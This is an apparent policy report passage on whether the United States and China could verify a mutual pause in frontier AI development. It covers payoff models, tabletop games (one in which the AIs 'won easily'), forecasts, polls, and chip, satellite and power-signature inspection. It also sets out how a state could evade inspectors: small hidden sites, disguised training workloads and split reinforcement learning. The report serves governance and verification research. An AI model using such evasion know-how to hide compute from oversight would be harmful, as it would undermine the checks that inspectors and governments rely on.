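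### What would reverse the pattern

An early pause could succeed if the leader were less sure of winning or found the pause more attractive. With a 50% chance of winning instead of 70%, the leader in the example would join once p exceeded about 1.5%. If companies could keep selling their existing models during the pause, making it worth 4 instead of 1, the leader's threshold would fall to about 1.4%. A convincing accident would also help by raising the leader's estimate of p above the threshold.

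The leader might also refuse to join a late pause. If it believed it had a 95% chance of winning an open race, it would join only if p exceeded about 7.6%, nearly twice the original threshold. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that when capabilities are far ahead of safety research, safety would take so long to catch up that the leader prefers to race and accept the danger. Waiting for clearer evidence before negotiating could therefore make the leader less willing to stop.

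*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a country that is behind sometimes holds off on using a risky technology until it catches up, if it is not very capable or the rivals are only moderately hostile. Its early caution would then be a poor guide to its behavior near parity.

Differing beliefs about p can prevent a pause that would otherwise succeed. If the follower puts p at 10% and the leader puts it at 2%, the follower wants a pause and the leader refuses. If the leader puts it at 10% and the follower at 3%, both join, but the follower is harder to deter because it is less afraid of the race that would follow detection. The chance of detection needed to deter it rises from about 30% to 53%. The first kind of disagreement is more likely in Washington's case, since American officials have expressed less concern about losing control than appears in Chinese documents. Warnings through the incident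 channel could bring the two estimates closer if each government believed them.

All these models treat a state as one decision-maker, which neither country is. Suppose the head of a laboratory or military agency agrees that the risk is 10% and would take full credit for victory, but counts a catastrophe as only −20. A secret project would be worth about 6.3 to that person, compared with 1 for the pause, even though it would be worth less than the pause to the state. The threat of a renewed race might not deter such a person either, because the whole country would suffer the consequences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this limit and point to the American electoral cycle, which can reward a president for short-term gains that harm the country later. In China, local officials who protect their laboratories could similarly undermine a pause.

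People inside a state can also restrain it. A secret project would need people with much the same skills as the engineers who signed the Pacing the Frontier letter. If enough of the project's engineers thought it dangerous, the government might be unable to cheat even when the payoffs favoured cheating.

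## What simulations, forecasts and opinion surveys suggest

People who play the two governments in simulations can agree to pause, especially when the US player wants to. In June 2026, forecasters put the chance of a real agreement before 2029 at 9%. Public opinion is harder to use as evidence, because people who want AI to slow down may change their minds if the other country carries on.

### Games with two governments

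In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about an AI race, participants play the American and Chinese governments and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. The game began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became more rule-bound the following year. Its lead facilitators have drawn lessons from 43 games played over nearly four years from September 2020.

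International agreements came up repeatedly in those games, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Unexpected crises could dramatically change a game's course. Cybersecurity also mattered a great deal, presumably because a team has less reason to fear falling behind if it can steal its rival's work, and less reason to trust a promise if it fears theft itself.

The games are better evidence about a late pause than an early one. Players know that the game is about transformative AI and that it will probably arrive before the session ends. Real officials do not know whether it will arrive soon, and their doubt is the main obstacle to an early pause. Players who agree to stop also give up nothing outside the game, which may make agreement too easy. On the other hand, some players may race because racing is more fun.

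Two runs of the AI Futures tabletop exercise bear more directly on mutual restraint because a different government wanted to stop in each. In the first, the American president's team was more worried about AI, and more competent, than the participants expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent government, and it considered American dominance as unacceptable as human extinction. The players representing laboratories, safety researchers and Europe behaved as they expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

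A participant who played in both runs attributed the difference to China's weaker leverage. That fits the models of a pause, in which a follower that catches the leader cheating may have no good way to respond. It also fits the distribution of compute, since Washington can threaten to restrict China's access to chips and Beijing has no equivalent threat against American laboratories.

Two games are very little evidence. If a pause had a 50% chance of success whichever country led it, the first run would still succeed and the second fail one time in four. The player representing the AI also drew its goals at random, and some of the possible goals were harmless to humans, so luck directly affected who won. The first run assumed that the American president wanted a pause, and getting a president to want one is the hardest part of the problem. Its result suggests that the rest might be manageable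 if a president did.

### Games with only Washington

RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, has run many more exercises on advanced AI, but they test something narrower. Girven, who works on them, wrote in October 2025 that his team had run 52 games based on nine crisis scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. Each game lasted two hours, so the average game had about 13 players. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total since then in the hundreds.

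Players in RAND's exercises act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security. In the format described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion of a scenario that is both an acute crisis for American security or the economy and a sign that AI is about to transform the world. According to RAND's report on another scenario, about a robot insurgency, the committee's task is to recommend an American response.

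Nobody in that format plays the Chinese leadership, so the exercises can show whether American officials would think of proposing a joint limit and what they would want from it, but not whether China would accept. The framing also matters, because a committee that has two hours to protect the United States from a crisis will probably look first at what Washington can do alone.

One set of games suggests that American players may doubt that limits would work. In the Viral Uplift scenario, an AI-enabled biological crisis, participants concluded that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible and preferred to invest in medical countermeasures and threat detection, according to ThinkTankWeekly's summary (2026) of *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). The report itself also recommends monitoring how AI capabilities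 spread. The players had good reason to prefer medical countermeasures to treaties, because the dangerous model in the scenario is already available. A pause would apply to models that nobody has trained yet, so the finding is stronger evidence against trying to recall dangerous capabilities than against stopping the development of new ones.

Officials may have learned more from other exercises than the public has. *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* reports that Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, organised a simulation of a US–China AI arms race in the White House Situation Room in 2022, and that its results are classified. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, recommended diplomatic channels with China and a simulation of the circumstances in which Washington might act to prevent a Chinese artificial general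 intelligence, and of the means it might use. Such an exercise would be useful for judging threats of sabotage, but it would need a Chinese team to show whether the threats led to restraint or retaliation.

Even in games that include a Chinese government, it matters who plays it. American experts disagree about whether Beijing's talk of controlling AI is sincere, so an American or British player has to pick a view before making a move. If the player picks the wrong one, the game shows how Americans would deal with an imagined China. That can still be useful, because it exposes assumptions that American officials might bring to a real crisis. A better test would have Chinese and American participants each play both governments and compare how the two groups play the same side. If Americans playing Beijing raced and Chinese players in the same position offered to pause, the difference would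 reveal a misperception that diplomats could correct.

### Forecasts of an agreement

The forecasting website Metaculus, where anyone can give a probability for a future event, has hosted several questions about American and Chinese limits on AI. The forecast of 9% before 2029 appeared there in early June 2026. The older questions concern a treaty "that controls or monitors AI development" and are listed in Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), *Forecasting AI Futures* and *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*.

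| What forecasters had to predict | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two countries "reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development" | June 2026 | 144 | 9% before 2029 |
| Both are party to a treaty | July 2025 | Not stated | 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 40% by 2040 |
| Both are party to a treaty | August 2025 | 22 | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 |
| Both have signed a treaty | January 2025 | 19 | 35% by 2030, 59% by 2035, 71% by 2040 |
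| Both have signed a treaty | August 2025 | 26 | 26% by 2030 |

The June 2026 question is the closest to mutual restraint and drew the most forecasters. Its title doesn't specify how strict the limit would have to be, so a compute cap, a pause or perhaps a ban on one dangerous capability could count. The forecast predates the July breach, the September summit and the talk of guardrails in Shenzhen. Those events could have raised or lowered it, since the two governments talked more about AI that autumn but Trump spoke out against slowing down.

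The treaty questions are stricter in that an informal agreement between leaders would not count, and looser in that a treaty that only monitored AI development would. The United States often signs treaties that its Senate never approves, so a forecaster could reasonably give signing a treaty a higher probability than being party to it. In August 2025 the gap was ten percentage points, but with about two dozen people on each question, a few new forecasters could have produced much of it.

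The differences shrink when the forecasts are converted into a chance per year, assuming that chance stays constant. A 9% chance before 2029 becomes a little under 4% a year from June 2026. The July 2025 forecast that both countries would be party to a treaty by 2030 becomes 4% to 5% a year. The forecasts for signing are higher, at about 7% to 8% a year.

The July 2025 forecast also implies that the yearly chance of a deal falls to about 3% in the 2030s. If forecasters expected growing danger to push the two governments into a deal, that chance should rise over time. They may think that a stronger temptation to cheat would cancel out the greater fear, or they may have given little thought to whether their figures for different years were consistent.

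Forecasters' record on this subject is too short to judge. An earlier question about a US–China AI treaty stood at 1% on Metaculus and resolved as "No", but predicting that a treaty will not appear soon takes little skill. Forecasters may also have underestimated the American lead in AI. In June 2026, 49 forecasters expected a lead of only about two months on 1 January 2027, on each of three measures, whereas estimates in late 2026 put it at roughly half a year and growing. If the people who made the 9% forecast also expected near parity, they may have misjudged each side's bargaining position.

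Forecasters give a full pause even less attention. Traders on one play-money market have put the chance of a formal, seriously enforced international moratorium on frontier AI development before 2034 at 23%. The higher figure partly reflects the later deadline. Traders in such markets lose no real money if they are wrong, and those who trade on a question about a moratorium may be unusually worried about AI.

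Forecasters think a government is much more likely to act alone. In a survey from 19 May to 10 June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) also gave 50% by 2030. The US government's order against Anthropic's models came two days after the survey closed, but it does not count as such a restriction because the company had already released them.

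The comparison with the 9% forecast is inexact because restricting a model's release is a smaller step than limiting development. It still suggests that forecasters think at least one government might accept restraint in some circumstances. They consider it more likely that one Western government would hold back a dangerous model than that the United States and China would agree on which models to hold back.

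### Waiting for an accident

In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) published a survey of 350 foreign policy experts about AI and world order in 2035. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that the experts considered a bilateral deal between the United States and China the most likely route to a binding agreement.

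That finding doesn't show how likely experts think a framework is. In CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, respondents chose who would most likely have driven a binding multilateral framework if one emerged by 2035. An expert who put the chance of any framework at 2% could still choose the bilateral route. Brandt and Segal themselves call it "a dim prospect". The answer does suggest that many experts think the two countries would have to settle matters between themselves before a wider treaty could work, which supports a bilateral approach over one through the United Nations.

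The same questionnaire included a separate question about the likelihood of a binding multilateral treaty on frontier AI by 2035, with verification or enforcement "beyond voluntary reporting". It gave International Atomic Energy Agency inspections as a comparison. This question is much better for judging mutual restraint than one about regulation in general, because a vague declaration would not count. However, a deal between only Washington and Beijing might not count either, because the treaty had to be multilateral.

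Respondents were more hopeful about what a shock could do. CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* found that more than 70% thought a serious AI accident, or a binding treaty, would make governance more coherent. Only 9% thought an accident would have minimal effect. But 53% thought a US–China conflict would fragment governance further, so an accident that each country blamed on the other might do more harm than good.

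The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or caused $100 billion in damage at 62% by 2050. If such an event happened, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and an even chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying these medians gives a rough overall chance of 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. A government that waits for an accident before negotiating could easily wait a decade while the race continues.

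The panel also estimated the risk of an AI-related catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the risk by 2050 at 1% if AI progressed slowly and 5% if it progressed rapidly. In the illustrative model of a pause, a United States with a 70% chance of winning the race joined only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 4.3%. A US government that accepted the experts' figures would thus refuse if it expected slow progress and narrowly agree if it expected rapid progress. The comparison is rough, because the model's payoffs are invented and the panel's estimates were not specific to an all-out race. But it shows how two reasonable officials could read the same forecasts and disagree about a pause because they expect AI to progress at different speeds.

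### What the public would accept

Ordinary Americans expect less harm from AI than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's public group gave a 35% chance of a major harm event by 2050, while experts gave 62%. A president who wanted a pause might therefore have to convince voters that the danger was serious, as well as persuade China to stop. The public group has about 1,400 members, and the institute weights their answers to match the American population. Many were especially engaged participants in earlier research, so they may be better informed than average.

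Support for slowing AI does not imply support for mutual restraint, because a person may want laboratories to be more careful and still agree with Bessent that the United States cannot stop while China carries on. Similarly, in polls from the early 1980s, large majorities of Americans favoured a freeze on nuclear weapons by both superpowers, but support fell sharply when pollsters added that the Soviet Union might cheat or come out ahead.

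Pollsters could measure this for AI by randomly dividing a sample into three groups. They would ask the first group whether their country should slow down alone, the second whether it should slow down if the other country promised to do the same, and the third whether it should do so if inspectors could check that promise. Comparing the first two groups would show how much reciprocity matters, and comparing the last two would show how much people distrust the other government. Asking only the first question would overstate public opposition to an agreement, while a question that didn't mention the other country could overstate support.

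Survey questions about national leadership are weaker evidence because they don't concern AI. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* reports that in 2025, 90% of Chinese respondents and 60% of Americans said their country should play an active part in world affairs. The Chinese survey, conducted with the Carter Center from April to June, also found that 69% thought their country's unique characteristics made it the greatest in the world, compared with 53% of Americans in July. The terms of an agreement would probably matter more to people than the general idea of restraint. The Chinese public might resent a freeze that kept China in second place but take pride in an agreement that treated China as an equal.

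Chinese survey answers about policy need especially careful interpretation. Respondents may hesitate to tell a stranger that they disagree with the government, and foreign organisations have to work through licensed Chinese survey firms, which limits what they can ask. The government's official position on AI supports both rapid development and human control, so respondents who agree with both repeat that position without revealing which they would prioritise. The usual Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so respondents asked about "AI safety" may as easily think of foreign hackers as of a system escaping its makers' control.

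Researchers can reduce the first problem with a list experiment. They give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with, then give the other half the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as that China should build AI as fast as possible even if other countries slow down. Suppose the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7 (these figures are invented). This would mean that about 60% of respondents agree with the sensitive statement, although no individual has revealed an opinion on it. If 85% agreed when asked directly, the 25-point gap would suggest that many people were giving the answer they thought was expected. The method needs large samples, and it cannot correct for a panel made up mostly of educated city dwellers.

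Even accurate polls would not matter equally in the United States and China. American voters can punish a president who accepts a bad agreement or refuses a good one, and a treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement would not need a Senate vote, but a later president could abandon it more easily. Public support would therefore matter more for keeping the United States in a long pause than for getting it to join.

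Chinese leaders do not face competitive national elections, so they could join or leave an agreement without majority support. They still watch public opinion because they fear unrest. If AI put large numbers of people out of work, that fear could give Beijing its own reason to make companies deploy AI more slowly. It would give Beijing much less reason to stop the training of new models, because few people would notice them until companies put them to use.

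## What could be verified

Inspectors could check a limit on large training runs better than most other forms of restraint, because such runs need thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. With good access, the United States and China could probably catch each other training a frontier-sized model at a declared data centre or building a very large hidden data centre. Small hidden sites, research on algorithms and the use of AI models inside laboratories to build their successors would be much harder to detect. Better algorithms also make small sites more dangerous every year, so checks that work at the start of a pause may not work two years later.

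In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed much of the scheme that later studies build on. Chips would record traces of what they did, developers would keep files that explained those traces, and governments would track chips so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

### The footprint of a large run

Suppose a developer trains a model using 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, the run takes about 14.5 million chip-days, or 145,000 chips working for 100 days. At 1.4 kW a chip, including cooling, they would draw roughly 200 MW. xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, needed about 300 MW, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

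A developer that wanted to hide might use a tenth as many chips. A site with 14,500 chips would draw about 20 MW and need about 1,000 days for the same run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, gives a price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, which would put the cost of the chips at roughly $450 million. Either government could afford that, so cost would not prevent cheating. The main protection is the length of the run, because in nearly three years inspectors would have many chances to find the site or hear about it from its staff.

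### Counting chips

Tracking would start at the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. With so few suppliers, inspectors could record each chip's serial number and follow the chip through testing, packaging and shipping to a particular data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect this to work for new chips, since nobody could currently build a secret factory to make them. They assume governments would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Inspectors would therefore need access to the Chinese factories that make Huawei's chips.

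Some verification could start soon. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) selects methods that governments could introduce within about a year, using existing legal powers, technology or institutions. The paper is about export controls, but a treaty would need much the same records of who owns each chip.

Chips that companies have already bought are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company that owns them, but have identified the buildings that house only 15%. Epoch looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, so governments that had to declare their chips would locate a much larger share. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could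 trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which would be enough for nearly seven simultaneous runs of the size in the example.

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. In its Plan A scenario, as Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. The project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The missing 1.5% of the present stock would be about 300,000 chips, twice as many as the example run uses. The project's researchers disagreed about how a covert project would go, and write in *Additional research for Plan A* that they remain substantially uncertain.

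Random checks can test whether owners still have the chips registered to them. Shavit proposes that inspectors pick serial numbers and ask the owner to produce those chips, on site or at a neutral location. If an owner had secretly moved 14,500 of 20.2 million registered chips to a hidden site, about 3,200 random checks would have a 90% chance of picking at least one of them. One missing chip would not prove much, since owners may lose or scrap a few, but several from the same owner would justify a closer look. The method cannot find chips that never entered the register, such as those smuggled before it existed.

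### Finding hidden sites

Hidden chips still need a building, electricity and cooling. Satellites can photograph a data centre under construction, and infrared cameras may detect the steady temperature of one in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both methods as feasible in less than a year, but warns that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on what companies publish about their own sites.

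Large data centres are much easier to find by satellite than small ones. In the test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW, the power draw of roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that size. The main clue is cooling equipment. A 10 MW site needs cooling towers that look out of place on a small building. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 0.1 MW site fits in a 12-metre container.

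The 20 MW site in the example is large enough for satellites to detect, so its owner would have to disguise it. Electricity records would help if the utility cooperated, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and a data centre's owner could generate its own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out deliberately hidden sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although a site at the top of that range would be hard to conceal.

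*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could put the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea, but only in demanding conditions. Satellites would probably detect the construction, but the finished site would be much harder to find. A cheater could more easily use a disused mine or, simpler still, an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff would attract no attention.

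### Inspecting declared sites

Shavit proposes a way for inspectors to check what the chips at a declared site have been doing. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would record a fingerprint of the piece of the model in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, containing the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would later read the fingerprints on a random sample of chips and ask for the transcripts of the runs that produced them. A full rerun would take as much computing as the original, but inspectors could test a transcript by rerunning short stretches of the training and checking whether they arrived at nearly the same model.

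Large runs are easy to sample. If 145,000 of 20.2 million chips took part in the example run, inspectors would need to examine only about 320 random chips to have a 90% chance of including one of them. Smaller runs require examining far more chips. Shavit estimated that to catch a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year out of 10 million. That would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. His guarantee covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit, because a fingerprint from before a run passed the limit doesn't show a violation.

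The scheme also depends on firmware that the owner cannot alter. Shavit accepts that a government with unlimited access to its own chips could defeat their protections, but he expects most tampering to leave physical damage that an inspector would notice.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks, intended not to all fail together. Each could in principle verify compliance alone. One uses security features built into chips, as Shavit's scheme does. Two others use separate devices. Network taps intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors measure physical signals such as power. The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

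Inspectors could attach some of the separate devices to chips already in use. A small computer cluster that both countries had secured could then rerun samples of the declared work and check that the power used matched the declared total. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* points out that taps work only if they intercept nearly all communication with the chips. Still, a cheater that wants to appear compliant has to evade detection every time.

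All these checks could expose trade or military secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues examined how states might verify five families of agreement, using pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose team led the work, says an ideal scheme would prove compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. Harack argues in *AI Verification* (2026) that new tools could come close to this. Shavit's fingerprints are an early example, because an inspector can match one to a transcript but cannot use it to reconstruct the model.

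Scher and colleagues' draft treaty depends less on new technology. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. A complete shutdown is simpler to verify than a limit, because it is easier to confirm that a data centre is off than to confirm what a running one is doing. But a shutdown would be much more expensive, because it would stop the services that companies sell.

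### Telling training from other work

Inference, the work of answering users' requests, would continue during a pause, so inspectors would need to recognise training hidden among it. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, roughly once a second. Their power use rises and falls with this cycle, whereas power use during inference fluctuates irregularly.

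In 2026 researchers tested several ways of detecting the difference. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 with an external probe, recording 930 five-second traces that covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI computing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used telemetry, the readings of power, memory use and other measures that chips already produce. The researchers had disguised 59 of its 93 training workloads as something else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated what a meter on a whole data centre's power supply would record.

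| Experiment | Readings | Undisguised training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power to one chip, 10 million times a second | 97% accuracy | Withstood many disguises, but not all |
| *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | Chip telemetry, once a second | 98.2% accuracy | 43% to 87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole site, at least twice a second | Caught at least 96%, with 1% false alarms | Caught at least 87% over a day, with 0.1% false alarms |

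The percentages are not directly comparable because the first two experiments measured accuracy and the simulation measured detection at a fixed false-alarm rate. In all three, disguise made training harder to detect. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of hiding training, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated their detection method. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, though much less often over a full day. In small-scale tests, it also meant the developer needed 93% to 267% more compute to get an equally good model, which would lengthen the 100-day example run to between 193 and 367 days.

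False alarms would be a nuisance even with a good meter. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute observation, a compliant data centre would set off about three alarms a day. Even if the rate were lowered to 0.1% a day for each data centre, 1,000 compliant data centres would together produce about one a day. Other computing that follows a similar cycle would add more. Inspectors would have to investigate each alarm, and governments might learn to ignore them.

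None of these experiments resembles a real inspection. Gargiulo and Kulp measured one chip, the suspect controls the hardware that produces the telemetry, and Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a working multi-chip site. Recordings cited in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) include short episodes of training hidden within declared inference, which is closer to what a cheater would do. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) avoids the classification problem by addressing how much total computation a site could have done with the power it used. With an upper bound on that total, inspectors would know how much secret work might fit alongside the declared work.

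### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

A hidden project needs people to build the site, run the chips and design the training. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the most advanced research, so a government could notice if a group of them changed jobs or disappeared from public view. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and look for contradictions.

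Baker and colleagues consider these methods the closest to ready, but cannot say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. Small sites are harder to expose this way because they employ fewer people. Intelligence agencies can investigate without the other state's permission, but they may be unable to share their evidence without revealing how they got it. The agencies' findings might be most useful for choosing which buildings to inspect.

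### Readiness and cost

The estimates of readiness in the table assume that governments want the checks to work.

| Method | How soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost at once (Baker and colleagues) | Small or loyal teams |
| Satellite images | Under a year (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*) | Sites below 10 MW and disguised buildings |
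| Tracking chip sales | About a year (*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*) | Chips already sold |
| Monitoring devices in data centres | One to two years (Astral Codex Ten, on Plan A) | Disguised work and gaps in coverage |
| Security features in chips | After substantial research, and perhaps new chips (Baker and colleagues) | Tampering and untrusted suppliers |

Baker and colleagues' view of monitoring devices is more cautious than the Plan A estimate. They expect cheaters to be able to get round both the devices and the chip features until researchers make substantial progress. The two judgements are compatible, since engineers could have a device ready in two years that a determined state could still fool. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has also recommended grants to organisations working on this technology, so he is not a disinterested judge of how soon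 it will be ready.

Verification would cost little compared with what companies spend on AI. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about Plan A, say the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. They also say that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that owners could declare. If so, most of the verification work would be routine, and most of the risk would come from compute outside those data centres.

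### Why a fixed limit decays

A FLOP limit restrains capability only while a given amount of compute yields about the same capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. The table applies that rate to the example run. A 10 MW site, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, would have about 7,100 chips.

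| Years of progress | Compute for the same capability | Time at a hidden 20 MW site | Time at a hidden 10 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,000 days | 2,030 days |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 333 days | 675 days |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 111 days | 225 days |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 37 days | 75 days |

A cheater could even finish sooner by waiting. The 20 MW site would finish on day 1,000 if it started at once with existing methods, but around day 700 if it waited a year for better algorithms.

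Legal runs would also become more capable. Under a fixed cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer could legally match the example run after about 18 months. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower the limit to compensate. But a lower limit would require more inspections. By Shavit's figures, a world with 10 million H100s would need about 6,000 chip checks a year to catch runs of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and about 77,000 to catch runs of 10²⁵ FLOP.

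Scher and colleagues start with a much lower cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and would require approval for any run above 10²² FLOP. At the speeds in the example, 290 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days on about 0.4 MW, and satellites would not find a site that small. Their draft therefore also bans unmonitored groups of more than 16 chips. Sixteen chips would take about five years to reach the cap, but after two more years of progress in algorithms, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 200 days.

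The threefold rate might not continue during a pause, because it was measured over years when laboratories competed to test ideas on ever more chips, and a pause would prevent many of those tests. But progress sometimes jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors might have little warning of another such discovery.

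### What inspectors would struggle to see

Research on algorithms leaves few physical traces, because a small group can develop many ideas with modest equipment. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence and enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also examine permitted medium-sized training runs for unfamiliar methods, since these would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that work on verification could also help people evade detection. Even honest inspectors might disagree about whether an idea was forbidden, though they would be much less likely to disagree about a count of chips.

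Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise than other training. The model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which is inference, and the developer updates its parameters afterwards. A developer could have dozens of sites generate attempts and send the results to one smaller site for the updates. Most of the sites would then appear to be serving customers. A meter that detects chips working in step, like Kimpson and colleagues', might miss them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. Network taps would be more useful here than power meters, because the sites would have to exchange data.

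A laboratory that had stopped training could still use its best model to write code, plan experiments and design a successor. This would look much the same on a power meter as work for customers. Inspectors would need to know who was using the model and for what, and finding this out is more intrusive than counting chips. A cruder check would compare a laboratory's total inference compute with the amount its customers had used.

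Distillation would be easier to spot at a declared site, where Shavit's transcripts would include the training data and inspectors might recognise another model's outputs in it. At a hidden site, the best evidence might be unusual use of the stronger model. The model's owner would be more likely than an inspector to notice this, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

A cheater that starts from a published open-weight model needs compute only for further training. Scher and colleagues' draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on such training, as Koopmanschap and Barten show in their comparison of treaty proposals. About 29 chips could reach that limit in 100 days.

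Undeclared chips would make every other violation easier to hide. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, enough for about 45 sites like the hidden one in the example. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis, so the amount these would add is unknown. Shavit considers them inefficient for the largest training runs, but smaller runs become more useful as algorithms improve.

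### Why a late pause needs tighter checks

Early in the race, a hidden site that needs nearly three years to train the model in the example is not an urgent threat, and inspections once or twice a year would leave time to react.

Late in the race, the same site could be dangerous within months. If developers already had models close to a decisive capability and the last step took a tenth of the example run (5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an illustrative figure), the hidden site could complete it in 100 days. Before then, inspectors would have to notice the site, rule out an innocent explanation and persuade their government, which would still need time to act. The 232 inspectors Shavit estimates would not be enough, because his estimate allows them up to 30 days after a run has ended to detect it. He notes that they could catch a run before it finished by aiming to detect a smaller one, but that would require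 more inspections.

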